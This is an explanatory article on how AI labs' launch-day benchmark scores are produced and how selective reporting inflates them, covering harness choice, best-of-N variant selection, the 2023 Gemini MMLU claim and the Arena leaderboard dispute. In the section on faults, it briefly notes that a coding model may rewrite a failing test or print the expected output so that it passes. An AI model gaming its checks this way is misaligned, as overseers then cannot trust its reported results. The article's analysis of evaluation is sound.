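# Can Benchmark Scores Published Before an AI Model's Release Be Trusted? Selective Reporting and Pre-Release Testing Agreements

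## How a benchmark score is produced before a model's release

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks, a correct answer or automatic check for each, and a rule for turning the results into a score, usually the percentage solved. Researchers relied on such tests long before chatbots. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a speech-recognition benchmark from the US Defense Department's research agency helped cause a long slump in AI funding after 1987, because the leading systems could not beat simple statistical methods. A result on the image benchmark ImageNet helped end the slump in 2012.

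Companies now also use benchmarks to sell models. When a company launches a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude), it publishes a table of scores that usually includes rivals' models. Almost nobody outside the company has used the new model by then, so its scores come either from the developer or from outsiders who were given early access. A first-party score is one that the model's developer produced and reported, and an outside score is one from any other organisation.

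### What goes into a score

The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a benchmark score as the output of a function with four inputs, f(model, settings, harness, scoring). A change to any of the four can change the score.

The harness, probably the least familiar of these, is the software that runs a model through a test. A language model takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. To test it on a job such as fixing a bug, the harness gives the model the task, carries out the commands it produces, returns the results and stops after a set time or number of attempts. The harness also determines the prompts, tools and memory used in the test. Even a plain quiz needs some of this software, because a program has to pick the model's answer out of a paragraph of prose, and a right answer in an unexpected format scores zero unless the programmer allowed for it.

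Companies also build harnesses around their own models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 command-line tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with its model Claude Fable 5.1, lists a score of 55.8% for that model, from runs in Anthropic's own Claude Code. It also lists 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leaderboard figure from a run in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic thinks the harness matters less in the newest version of the benchmark. Still, each score reflects both a model and a harness, so a reader cannot tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap is due to the model.

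Benchmark questions that are on the web can end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident. A held-out set is a set of test questions kept from developers so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. The research group Epoch AI wrote 350 new problems for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and made only twelve of them public, according to its *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Developers use the term "held-out" more loosely. In *Gemini*, the launch report for its Gemini models, Google applied it to its programming test Natural2Code because the questions had never been on the web. This protected the questions from accidental leakage, but Google wrote and ran the test itself, so they were not hidden from the developer.

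Near the end of training, a developer usually has several versions of a model it could test. It saves copies during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can train any of them further, for example to give shorter answers, refuse more strictly, or code better. Every version that the developer could release is a variant. Anthropic mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It also released one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) in two forms, as Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9%, five points above Fable. The standard errors were about two points, so the gap is probably real, even though both forms have the same weights.

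### Three routes to the public

A score can come from the developer's own run, from an outside tester with pre-release access (permission to test the model before the public can use it), or from an outside tester who uses the released model like any other customer. These three sources differ in who controls which parts of the process.

| Route | Who controls the model | Who controls the questions | Who controls the setup | Who controls publication |
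|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own run | Developer picks the variant | Developer picks the benchmarks and sometimes writes them | Developer | Developer |
| Outside tester, pre-release access | Developer supplies the variant | Tester | Tester, within the access it gets | Tester, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Outside tester, released model | Developer, through its public service | Tester | Tester, within the product's limits | Tester |

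The developer keeps control of the model even after release, because testers can evaluate only what the company's servers provide. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when several organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 earlier in 2026, the model refused some test prompts or the service passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Most launch-day scores come from the developer's own runs. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. On launch day, September 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) also published results from tests it ran with pre-release access. The model scored 59.1% in its run of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. Anthropic reported 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. The 1.8-point gap from the no-tools score is small, and the setups may have differed. In the Artificial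 Analysis runs, Anthropic's service sent safety-flagged requests to older models, which produced about 4% of the output.

Outside testers try to treat all models alike. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes clear instructions without worked examples, and a standard setting for the randomness of the output unless the developer recommends another setting. Artificial Analysis' founders worry that the model a developer offers through private early access could differ from the public one. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, they described opening accounts under other names and repeating the tests unannounced. Other outside testers collect opinions, such as Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous replies.

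Developers' scores often agree with outside scores on the same test. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. This is good evidence against widespread inflation of GPQA scores, but it does not show whether a developer chose to report GPQA because its model did well on it.

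### One launch, from checkpoints to table

Three weeks before a launch, a developer might have four candidate models left: the last two checkpoints and two further-trained versions of the newer one. They might score 70, 71, 71 and 74 on a coding benchmark.

The team first chooses a *variant*. It can release the one that scored 74, which is legitimate because picking the best version is a large part of developing a model. It can also release one that scored 71, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, but publish the 74. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 was to test the final snapshot unless it noted otherwise. This ties the score to the released model, though the final snapshot may have been chosen because it scored best in an earlier comparison.

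The team also chooses which *run* to report. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model's score varies from run to run. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of a test's 200 questions correctly, about two runs in three will score within three points of 80%. The team can average several runs, as Anthropic did with five for most of its launch table, or it can test N runs or variants and publish only the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until the 95% confidence interval for its overall index is about one point either way.

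The *harness* and its settings give the team the most room to change the score. The team can rewrite the prompt, add a search tool, extend the time limit or let the model reason for longer. More effort can also lower a score. The FrontierCode benchmark fails any change to a file outside the task, even a helpful one, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made more of these changes at higher effort settings. Its score peaked at medium effort. Anthropic quotes that peak, 63.6% on the longer version of the test, although its standard setting for the launch table was maximum effort. It also charted the results at the other levels. Anthropic disclosed that adding an instruction to be brief reduced the stray edits, and it left that instruction out of the reported runs. A less careful developer could have used the instruction in its reported runs without disclosing it.

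Next the team decides which benchmarks go in the table. It may have run thirty and have room for a dozen. Readers cannot infer much from a benchmark's absence. Anthropic's summary table for Fable 5.1 omits FrontierCode, where the model scored slightly below its predecessor, but it also omits FrontierSWE v2, where the model led. The table includes five rows in which an older Claude model or GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

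Anthropic took most of its scores for *comparison models* from their developers' reports or from public leaderboards. Its summary table had no score for one rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, in six of 14 rows. Two months later, the Fable 5.2 table printed in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lacked a score for at least one of the two rivals in four of ten rows. A developer could fill such gaps by testing the rivals itself, but that costs money and introduces a different bias, because a team that knows its own model well may run a competitor's model badly.

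Release timing affects which models appear in a benchmark table. A developer that launches a week before a rival can compare its model only with the rival's older, weaker one. Commercial dates also affect release schedules. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 shortly before its stock-market debut. A developer can also announce scores for a model it has not finished.

Finally, the developer decides whether to publish the score at all. Google left out its results on LAMBADA, a language test, after it checked for leaked test data and found problems. That omission was a reason to trust the report more. Another developer might leave out a score because it was embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of omission apart unless someone explains them.

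Readers therefore depend on the developer's own account of what it did, which can be wrong without any bad intent. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include that change.

### Selection effects and other faults

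If the imaginary team tests four variants with three harnesses and runs each combination five times, it has sixty scores for a single cell of its table. Even if each score is an honest measurement, publishing only the highest gives the reader a distorted picture. This distortion, which arises when someone chooses which results to publish based on how they came out, is called a selection effect. The highest score partly reflects a better variant or harness and partly reflects luck, which won't carry over to the customer's use of the model. Choosing which benchmarks to report can also make the model look better than it is, even if every score in the table is correct.

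Three other faults can also make a score misleading, and people often run them together with selection.

Contamination means that test questions, or something very close to them, got into the training data. In the Gemini report, Google recorded a score of 87.8% for its largest model, Gemini Ultra, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. After a hundred extra training steps on web pages that corresponded to the benchmark's practice questions, the model scored 96.0%. The second test used one example in the prompt instead of ten, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable. Google did not use the higher score in its table.

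A benchmark can also contain errors. DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, grades each solution with hidden tests. Anthropic complained that these tests were often written with only one reference solution in mind, so some valid programs from Fable 5.1 failed. Anthropic has an interest in explaining its own model's failures this way. If it is right, the published score of 67.4% is too low, an error that selective reporting would be unlikely to produce.

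Finally, a model can exploit a flaw in the scoring. A coding model asked to make a failing test pass may rewrite the test, or write a program that only prints the expected output.

Different checks expose these faults. If the chosen variant scored well by luck, its score should fall when it is run again on the same questions. A contaminated model will score just as well on the second run but worse on new questions of equal difficulty. Finding a faulty answer key or an exploit requires reading what the model wrote. The faults also compound. If one of the sixty runs gained points through a loophole, it is more likely than the others to be the one in the table.

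### A historical case: Gemini and MMLU, December 2023

Google announced Gemini on December 6, 2023. Its main claim was about MMLU, then one of the best-known benchmarks, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The benchmark's creators had estimated the experts' score at 89.8%. On its product page, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that the evaluations used different prompting techniques.

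OpenAI's 86.4% was a "5-shot" score, meaning that the prompt included five sample questions with answers before the new question. Google used a new method for Gemini Ultra, in which the model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, Google discarded all 32 and used the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. Google tuned the agreement threshold for each model on a separate set of questions.

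In the technical report Google also gave results for both models under the same methods:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page: new method against 5-shot | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |
| New method for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |
| 32 reasoned answers, without the fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| 5-shot for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
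| Single most likely answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |

Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 under only one of the four matched methods, the one Google had devised. In that method, the model reasons through each question 32 times, and a rule determines when to ignore the reasoning. The reasoning alone raised Ultra's score by only one point, and the rule added five more, while GPT-4's entire gain came from the reasoning. The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts also depends on this method, since Ultra's 5-shot score is six points below theirs.

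Google disclosed the less flattering numbers in the report's main table and an appendix. It also ran GPT-4 with the new method and tuned the threshold for it. The new method may also have brought out an ability that the older one missed. But the product page showed Ultra ahead by 3.6 points, and readers had to open the report to learn that it was behind by 2.7 under the usual method. In the Latent Space interview, one founder of Artificial Analysis remembered the method as using 32 worked examples for every topic, when the 32 were actually the model's own attempts at each question.

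Customers could not check the headline score on the day it was announced because Ultra was not yet on sale. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was still refining it with further training and would release it early the next year. A later edition of Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), described two variants of the Gemini family, one for Google's chat app and one for developers, and gave the same 90.04% for Ultra. The smaller Gemini Pro was released to the public in December, and outside researchers soon tested it. They measured 65.22% on MMLU with 5-shot prompting, according to *GardenBench* by Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), compared with Google's 5-shot figure of 71.8%.

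## Three views of the scores published at launch

Critics of selective reporting distrust launch scores because the company that wants a high score also decides what to test and what to publish. Arena, the leaderboard built on users' votes, regards private testing before release as ordinary product development and expects any bias from it to fade. OpenAI argues that a gap between two scores often comes from how the test was set up, and that a model should be tested the way its developer runs it.

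### The interested party chooses

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for distrust in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large developers tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) before a launch, and that Arena published scores only for variants the developers went on to release.

The chance that the published score is too high rises quickly with the number of variants tested. Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes the highest score, and each measured score is as likely to be above the true value as below it. The published score is too high unless every score was low, which has a probability of (1/2)^N for N variants if the errors are independent. It is therefore too high three times in four with two variants, and 31 times in 32 with five. Singh and colleagues show more generally that the expected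 value of the best score is higher than that of an ordinary submission, as long as measured scores vary at all.

An outsider can't subtract the excess because, as Yang and Chen (2026) note in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, the losing variants, their number and their resemblance to one another are all private. Near-identical variants make nearly the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions, so the best of ten will score barely higher than a typical one. If the variants fail on different questions, luck can raise the best score further. Yang and Chen therefore asked how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being good evidence that the developer is ahead. They give the answer as a curve because it changes with the resemblance one assumes.

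Singh and colleagues also object that the practice is unfair to other developers. If only some developers test many variants, a company with weaker models can rank above one with stronger models. Each private variant also gives its developer more of the questions that Arena's users ask, and the developer can train on those. The score then partly measures how well a company has adapted to Arena's users.

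The founders of Artificial Analysis developed a similar distrust for practical reasons. One of them told Latent Space that they had to run the tests themselves because every lab prompted the models differently, and the prompt can easily decide which model scores higher when the gap is a few points. He thought the biggest problem was that once everyone watches a benchmark, researchers work on whatever it measures, so scores can rise faster than the model's usefulness even if no test questions leak. His example was competition mathematics, where models had become exceptional without a matching gain in everyday work. Independent testing does not solve this problem, and the founders' only remedy is to keep building new tests.

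Freedman and Hadfield (2026) state the principle behind these complaints in the title of their commentary, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Singh and colleagues would still allow private testing. They grant that it lets the public try models in development and that developers need anonymity before a release. But they reject the option to withdraw a score after seeing it, because they find no reasonable scientific justification for it.

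Several of these authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of its models seemed to appear in too few match-ups. They disclose this in the paper. It is a reason to check how they chose their examples and simulation settings, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### Private testing is product development

In its *FAQ*, Arena defends pre-release testing by explaining that AI companies already try many variations of a model privately to find the best one before a release. Arena opens part of this testing to ordinary users, who compare the candidates under codenames and whose votes influence which version the company releases. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said this benefits both developers and users, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

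On this account, much of what critics call inflation is correct measurement. If one of ten variants really is better than the rest and the developer releases it, its higher score is accurate. Arena holds that any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement.

The part of the score due to luck should shrink as Arena collects votes from new users with new questions, whereas a fixed test would repeat the same questions. The new votes arrive after the developer has chosen a variant, so they can't have influenced that choice. Suppose a variant's first 2,000 votes happened to put it 12 points too high. After another 2,000 votes the excess would be roughly 6 points, and after 10,000 it would be about 2. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena labels such a score preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

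Arena also denies favouring some developers. It says that any developer may submit as many variants as the system has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs in the months they monitored, and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts may be right, since the option could have been open to labs that hadn't heard of it. Arena published rules for pre-release testing in March 2024, but it did not promise to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants until after the criticism. The current policy includes that statement.

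Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of Arena's founders, defended pre-release testing in *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a Latent Space interview recorded in late 2025, by saying that people enjoy trying secret models before anyone else. He also said that no company can pay to get on the leaderboard or off it. But Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks.

### Whether to publish the scores of unreleased models

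Arena and its critics disagree most sharply about the variants that are never released. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use. When it was still called LMArena, it explained that this lets people try the models themselves and verify the results. A score for a model that nobody else can run has to be taken on trust, and it doesn't help readers choose a model.

The rule is also meant to stop a developer from advertising the highest score it got in testing while selling a different model, a purpose Arena stressed when the paper came out. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, quoted this reply in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) and found it disappointing because he thought it skipped the paper's most interesting point. A developer can test dozens of variants, release the one that scored highest and leave the other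 scores unpublished. The released model's score is then the highest score from testing, so Arena's rule has no effect.

Willison wanted a footnote to the top entry giving the number of variants the developer had tried and the scores of those it didn't ship, though he did not ask for unreleased models to be ranked. Readers could then see whether, say, 21 variants all scored well, which would probably mean the developer had built a strong family of models, or whether one scored far above the rest, which would be reason to suspect luck or a style that happens to please voters. Singh and colleagues go further and want every score published on submission, with no way to retract it.

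Arena's verification argument is a good reason to keep unreleased models out of the ranking. It is a weaker reason to withhold the footnote, because nobody would use those scores to pick a model, only to see how many models the winner was chosen from. Commercial secrecy is a better objection, since publishing scores before a launch could reveal what a company is working on. Publishing them after the launch would reveal less. Requiring permanent publication might also lead developers to return to private testing, where the public would see none of the results, though neither side has shown how many developers would do this.

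Arena's current policy still provides for sharing an unreleased model's results privately with the developer and then removing the model, so it has not settled the dispute in the critics' favour.

### The developer knows how to run its model

OpenAI's argument is about the harness, and it applies even if a developer tests one variant once and publishes everything. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* appeared in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the benchmark's puzzle games under the official harness. OpenAI started from the fact that a score reflects choices about settings, prompts and software as well as the model.

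Some of those choices matter because of how the developer trained the model. OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before they act and to keep that reasoning as a task goes on. When the record gets too long, the system summarises it and continues, which OpenAI calls compaction. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex work the same way. If a harness deletes the reasoning after every move, the model has to work out the task afresh each time. It was never trained to do that, and users of those products never see it happen. OpenAI attributes the resulting low scores to the harness, and advises anyone comparing models to use the settings of its own products.

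Outsiders do make such mistakes. OpenAI reports that it had already traced other low scores to generic harnesses that dropped the reasoning. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks itself and has no model to sell, warns that bugs can occur at every stage of a test and that any two scores are hard to compare. It also inferred from its comparison of GPQA scores that developers rarely overestimate scores systematically.

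There is still a case for a neutral harness. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, while a developer's own harness shows how well one model can do with the features built for it. Someone buying access to a model may care more about the developer's version, but someone who wants to know which model performs best without those features needs the standard one. OpenAI also had to advise its customers to switch these settings on, so presumably some customers were working without them.

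### Common ground and open disputes

The disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchanges suggests. None of these arguments depends on developers inventing numbers. Arena accepts that selection inflates a score while a model has few votes, and its critics accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Both sides want more disclosure than was usual in early 2025, though they differ on how much. Nearly everyone involved has a commercial interest, including Artificial Analysis, which does private benchmarking for AI companies.

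The views differ first on the size of the best-of-N effect. Singh and colleagues supported their case with simulations and trials on the live leaderboard, and Arena replied with its own, much smaller estimate. The size depends on how noisy the scores are, how much the variants really differ, and what counts as a real difference. Willison noted that Arena's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. A variant that wins on such features will keep winning with new votes, but people can still reasonably doubt that it is the better model.

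Another question is what counts as the same model and a fair setup. Willison recalled that, weeks before the paper, the Llama 4 model that had risen to the top of Arena turned out to differ from the one Meta released. Everyone agrees that this should not happen, but harnesses are harder to judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them along with the cost, but rules out a harness custom-made for the benchmark. This distinction is less clear for a general feature that a company improved while watching its benchmark scores.

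OpenAI's argument does not address whether developers leave out bad results. A company can have excellent reasons for its choice of harness and still omit the benchmarks on which its model did badly. The critics infer omission mainly from developers' incentives and from the fact that the unpublished results are private. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders ran the missing tests and found that models tended to score poorly on them.

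The parties also differ over how independent a tester with pre-release access can be. Artificial Analysis says that labs have never objected to its unannounced repeat tests, because each lab wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results either. That incentive is plausible for a public ranking with many rivals, but weaker when one company invites one evaluator to examine one model. An evaluator that needs access to the company's next model also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described outside safety evaluators as working without uniform rules, under a lopsided balance of power and with potential conflicts of interest.

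Finally, they disagree about how far later testing can correct the launch scores. Arena relies on new votes, which correct for luck in the choice of a variant. Artificial Analysis relies on retesting the public version, which can reveal that a company supplied a different model before launch. Neither method recovers the scores of the rejected variants, and some customers will have chosen a model based on the old score before the corrected one appears.

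## How much does picking the best private variant raise a score?

Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, and its developer tests it on 100 of them. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the developer repeats the test ten times with fresh questions and publishes only the highest score, that score will average about 77%, because the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard errors, or about 7 points, above the middle.

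All seven points are luck, since the model was the same each time. Luck matters less on a longer test. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the best of ten scores falls to about 72%. Reusing the same 100 questions also narrows the range, because the model will always solve some of them and never solve others. If it always solves 60, never solves 20 and has an even chance on each of the other 20, its average is still 70%, but the best of ten runs would be around 73%.

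When a developer compares variants instead of repeating one test, the highest score reflects both luck and real differences in quality. Most of what outsiders know about how much each contributes comes from Arena, where developers have tested dozens of variants and both critics and operators have estimated the size of the effect.

### From votes to ratings

Arena could rank models by the share of users' votes they win, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look strong. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. The method gives every AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

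P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

A program then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Two models don't have to be compared directly, because their results against shared opponents place both on the same scale. For publication, Arena multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. On this scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model ten points ahead should win 51.4%.

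It takes many votes to detect a gap of ten rating points. If two models are equally good, the win rate over 3,000 votes has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about six. Singh and colleagues give the general formula as 347.4/√n for n votes, which comes to 6.3 points at 3,000 votes, 7.8 at 2,000 and 11 at 1,000. The real errors are probably somewhat larger, because lopsided match-ups provide less information than even ones.

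### Luck and merit in the winning score

Let the true ratings of a developer's variants form a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and let the voting add random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). Now let m be the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve, one with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected lead of the best measured variant over the developer's average variant is then

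m · √(τ² + σ²).

The factor m grows slowly with the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first five variants therefore give just over half the benefit of 50.

To split the lead into luck and merit, consider a variant that scored well above the others. If the variants hardly differ and the votes are noisy, it was probably lucky. If the variants differ a lot and the votes are precise, it is probably good. On average, the share of the lead that is error equals the share of the variance that comes from error, σ²/(τ² + σ²). Multiplying this by the lead gives an expected error of

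m · σ² / √(τ² + σ²),

and the remainder, m · τ² / √(τ² + σ²), is real. With 27 variants and σ = 6, roughly the value for 3,000 votes, the results in rating points are:

| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Expected lead over the average variant | Part that is error | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| 15 | 32.3 | 4.5 | 27.8 |

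The more a developer's variants differ, the larger its advantage from private testing and the smaller the error in its score. When the variants differ widely, nearly all of the advantage reflects a better model, at least by the taste of Arena's voters, while the smaller advantage from nearly identical variants is mostly luck. At 3,000 votes, luck alone can't plausibly explain a gain of 50 or 100 points.

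### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues first assembled records of about two million votes, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena removes private models from the data it publishes, so they looked for those on the site itself. From January to March 2025 they ran a program that used the site like a visitor, for about 150 battles a day, and asked the models to identify themselves. Arena discards a vote if a model has revealed its identity, so the program had little effect on the ratings.

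Many of the models answered, including one codenamed Kronus, which replied 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta. Singh and colleagues used such answers to attribute 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that take images. Meta launched its Llama 4 models soon after these tests. In the abstract of the version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta, but they add that the company made one model public after the 27 tests and that this model took second place.

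The count of 27 Meta variants is approximate because language models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own test models replied that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 were attributed to Meta based on one to four answers each. The count probably also missed some Meta variants, since 14 private models never gave a usable answer. Arena's published reply lists six claims it considers false, and the count of 27 is not among them.

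Even an exact count of the variants would not give the formula's N, because Llama 4 was a family of models. Some of the 27 may have been candidates for different products, and others may have been experiments that Meta never meant to release. τ is also unknown because the variants' ratings are private. If all 27 were near-copies competing for one place, the winner's rating after 3,000 votes would be about 12 points too high, and the error would be smaller if they differed more.

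Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were already testing several private versions at once before the three months their data cover. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on November 20 and regained it with another version a day later. They consider this unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once. The timing is some evidence for that, but Google could also have had its next version ready for ordinary reasons.

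### Two trials with real voters

Because they could not see the scores of other companies' variants, Singh and colleagues tested models from Cohere. In March 2025 they submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1,052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1,069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models ranked between them.

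Arena objected that the result was ordinary statistical noise because the margins overlap. It also complained that the paper had left out the margins, although Arena had supplied them. The revised paper includes them.

Arena is right about the noise. If these are 95% margins, as is usual, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes. With errors that large, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score, which adds about six points on average when the two entries are identical. The trial is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it, because a single pair of scores could have come out almost anywhere from 0 to 30 points apart.

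The second trial was closer to what a developer would do. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both reached the final round of Cohere's own selection. Each was slightly better on different internal benchmarks. In Arena's voting, one scored 1,097 (margin of error 25 to 29 points) and the other 1,059 (18 to 23 points), with nine models ranked between them.

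A gap of 38 points is a little over twice its standard error, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. Taken at face value, the gap suggests a spread of about 24 points among variants, which would make about four-fifths of the winner's lead real. But one pair is a poor basis for estimating a spread, and Singh and colleagues describe the two ratings as the extreme ends of the scores they obtained, so there may have been less extreme ones. Still, the trial shows how private testing can help a developer without any deception. Cohere's own tests had not distinguished the two versions, but a few hundred to a thousand votes on each probably did.

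### Fifty points, a hundred points or eleven

The public argument was mostly about a simulation in which Singh and colleagues calculated how the highest measured rating rises as a developer tests more variants from a family with an average rating of 1,200. A summary of findings in their revised paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. Twice as many variants can't produce half the gain under the same assumptions, so the two numbers must come from different simulations.

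The 100-point gain is probably left over from the paper's first version. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note giving Arena's side, criticizes a graph that showed a gain of that size. The 50-point result deserves more weight, because the appendix explains how it was calculated. Neither number appears in the NeurIPS abstract or on the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for the conference, which keep the Aya Vision trials and a simulation of two competing developers.

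Arena objected mainly that the original graph showed only the maximum of a growing number of random draws from a bell curve. The width of the curve determined the size of the gain, and Singh and colleagues had chosen that width without using Arena's data. The graph also combined luck with real differences between variants.

Arena then ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data and using identical submissions. After 50 tests and 3,000 votes, the highest rating was about 11 points too high.

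For the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulated individual battles and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. This resolves the complaint about method, but the result still depends on an assumed spread between the variants. The formula above gives the spread they must have used. With 20 variants, m is 1.87, so a 50-point gain requires a total standard deviation of nearly 27. Voting noise at 3,000 votes accounts for little of that, which leaves a spread of about 26 points between the variants themselves. Only about three of the 50 points would then be error. The 100-point figure would require a spread of about 65 points among ten variants, which seems a lot for the last candidates from one project.

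The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone raises a score. The appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants at 3,000 votes, but it approximates m as √(2 ln N), which is too high for such a small N (2.80 instead of 2.25). The exact value gives about 14 points, compared with Arena's 11. The rest of the apparent disagreement is about whether a real difference between variants should count as inflation.

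In the same appendix, Singh and colleagues assume a true spread of 20 points among variants. They put the expected lead at about 56 points for 50 variants and describe all of it as a bias that no number of votes will remove. This is misleading if the question is whether the released model deserves its rating, because voters really do like the winning variant more than the average one. By the formula, only about four points would be undeserved.

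But Arena also went too far when it called the boost from pre-release testing minimal. The implied difference in quality is small, since an undeserved 11 points raises a model's predicted win rate against an equally good model from 50% to only 51.6%. On a crowded leaderboard, though, a boost that size can be worth several places, and four models separated the identical Aya entries. This matters because companies advertise their rank and few readers check the margins of error.

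### The rival who submits once

The remaining objection is that private testing can be unfair even if every rating is accurate. Suppose company A's variants have an average true rating of 1,200 and company B's an average of 1,220, both with a spread of 15 points. A tests 27 variants on Arena and releases the winner. B doesn't know it can do this and submits one variant, chosen without knowing what Arena's voters like. A's model will enter the leaderboard at about 1,232 and B's at about 1,220, although B's models are better on average.

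The ranking is correct for the two released models, as Arena would point out. Company A's model has a true rating of about 1,228, and a customer who shares the voters' taste should choose it. The ranking misleads only people who use it to compare the two companies' ability to build models, as investors and journalists often do. Company B also has a better variant than the one it released, and could have found it with the same private testing.

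How much B loses depends on whether it could have identified that variant with its own tests. Every developer runs internal tests, and good tests might recover much of the 28 points. But the second Aya trial suggests that internal tests can miss what Arena's voters notice. If so, testing many variants on Arena is valuable, and it matters a great deal which developers know they can do it.

Luck can also put the released models in the wrong order. If all 27 of A's variants have a true rating of 1,200, the highest-rated one will show about 1,212 and will probably rank above a single submission from B with a true rating of 1,208.

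Arena denied that the large companies had an advantage. It said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is good evidence that Arena did not turn Cohere away, but weaker evidence that smaller developers knew to ask for private testing, because Cohere had never tested privately on the main leaderboard before Singh and colleagues began their experiments.

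### What a developer learns from the votes

Testing private variants also gives developers more of users' prompts. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of Arena's prompts when they tested one Cohere variant and 19.4% when they tested three. Popular models can receive far more. On January 31, 2025, a private Google model codenamed Enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 battles they sampled.

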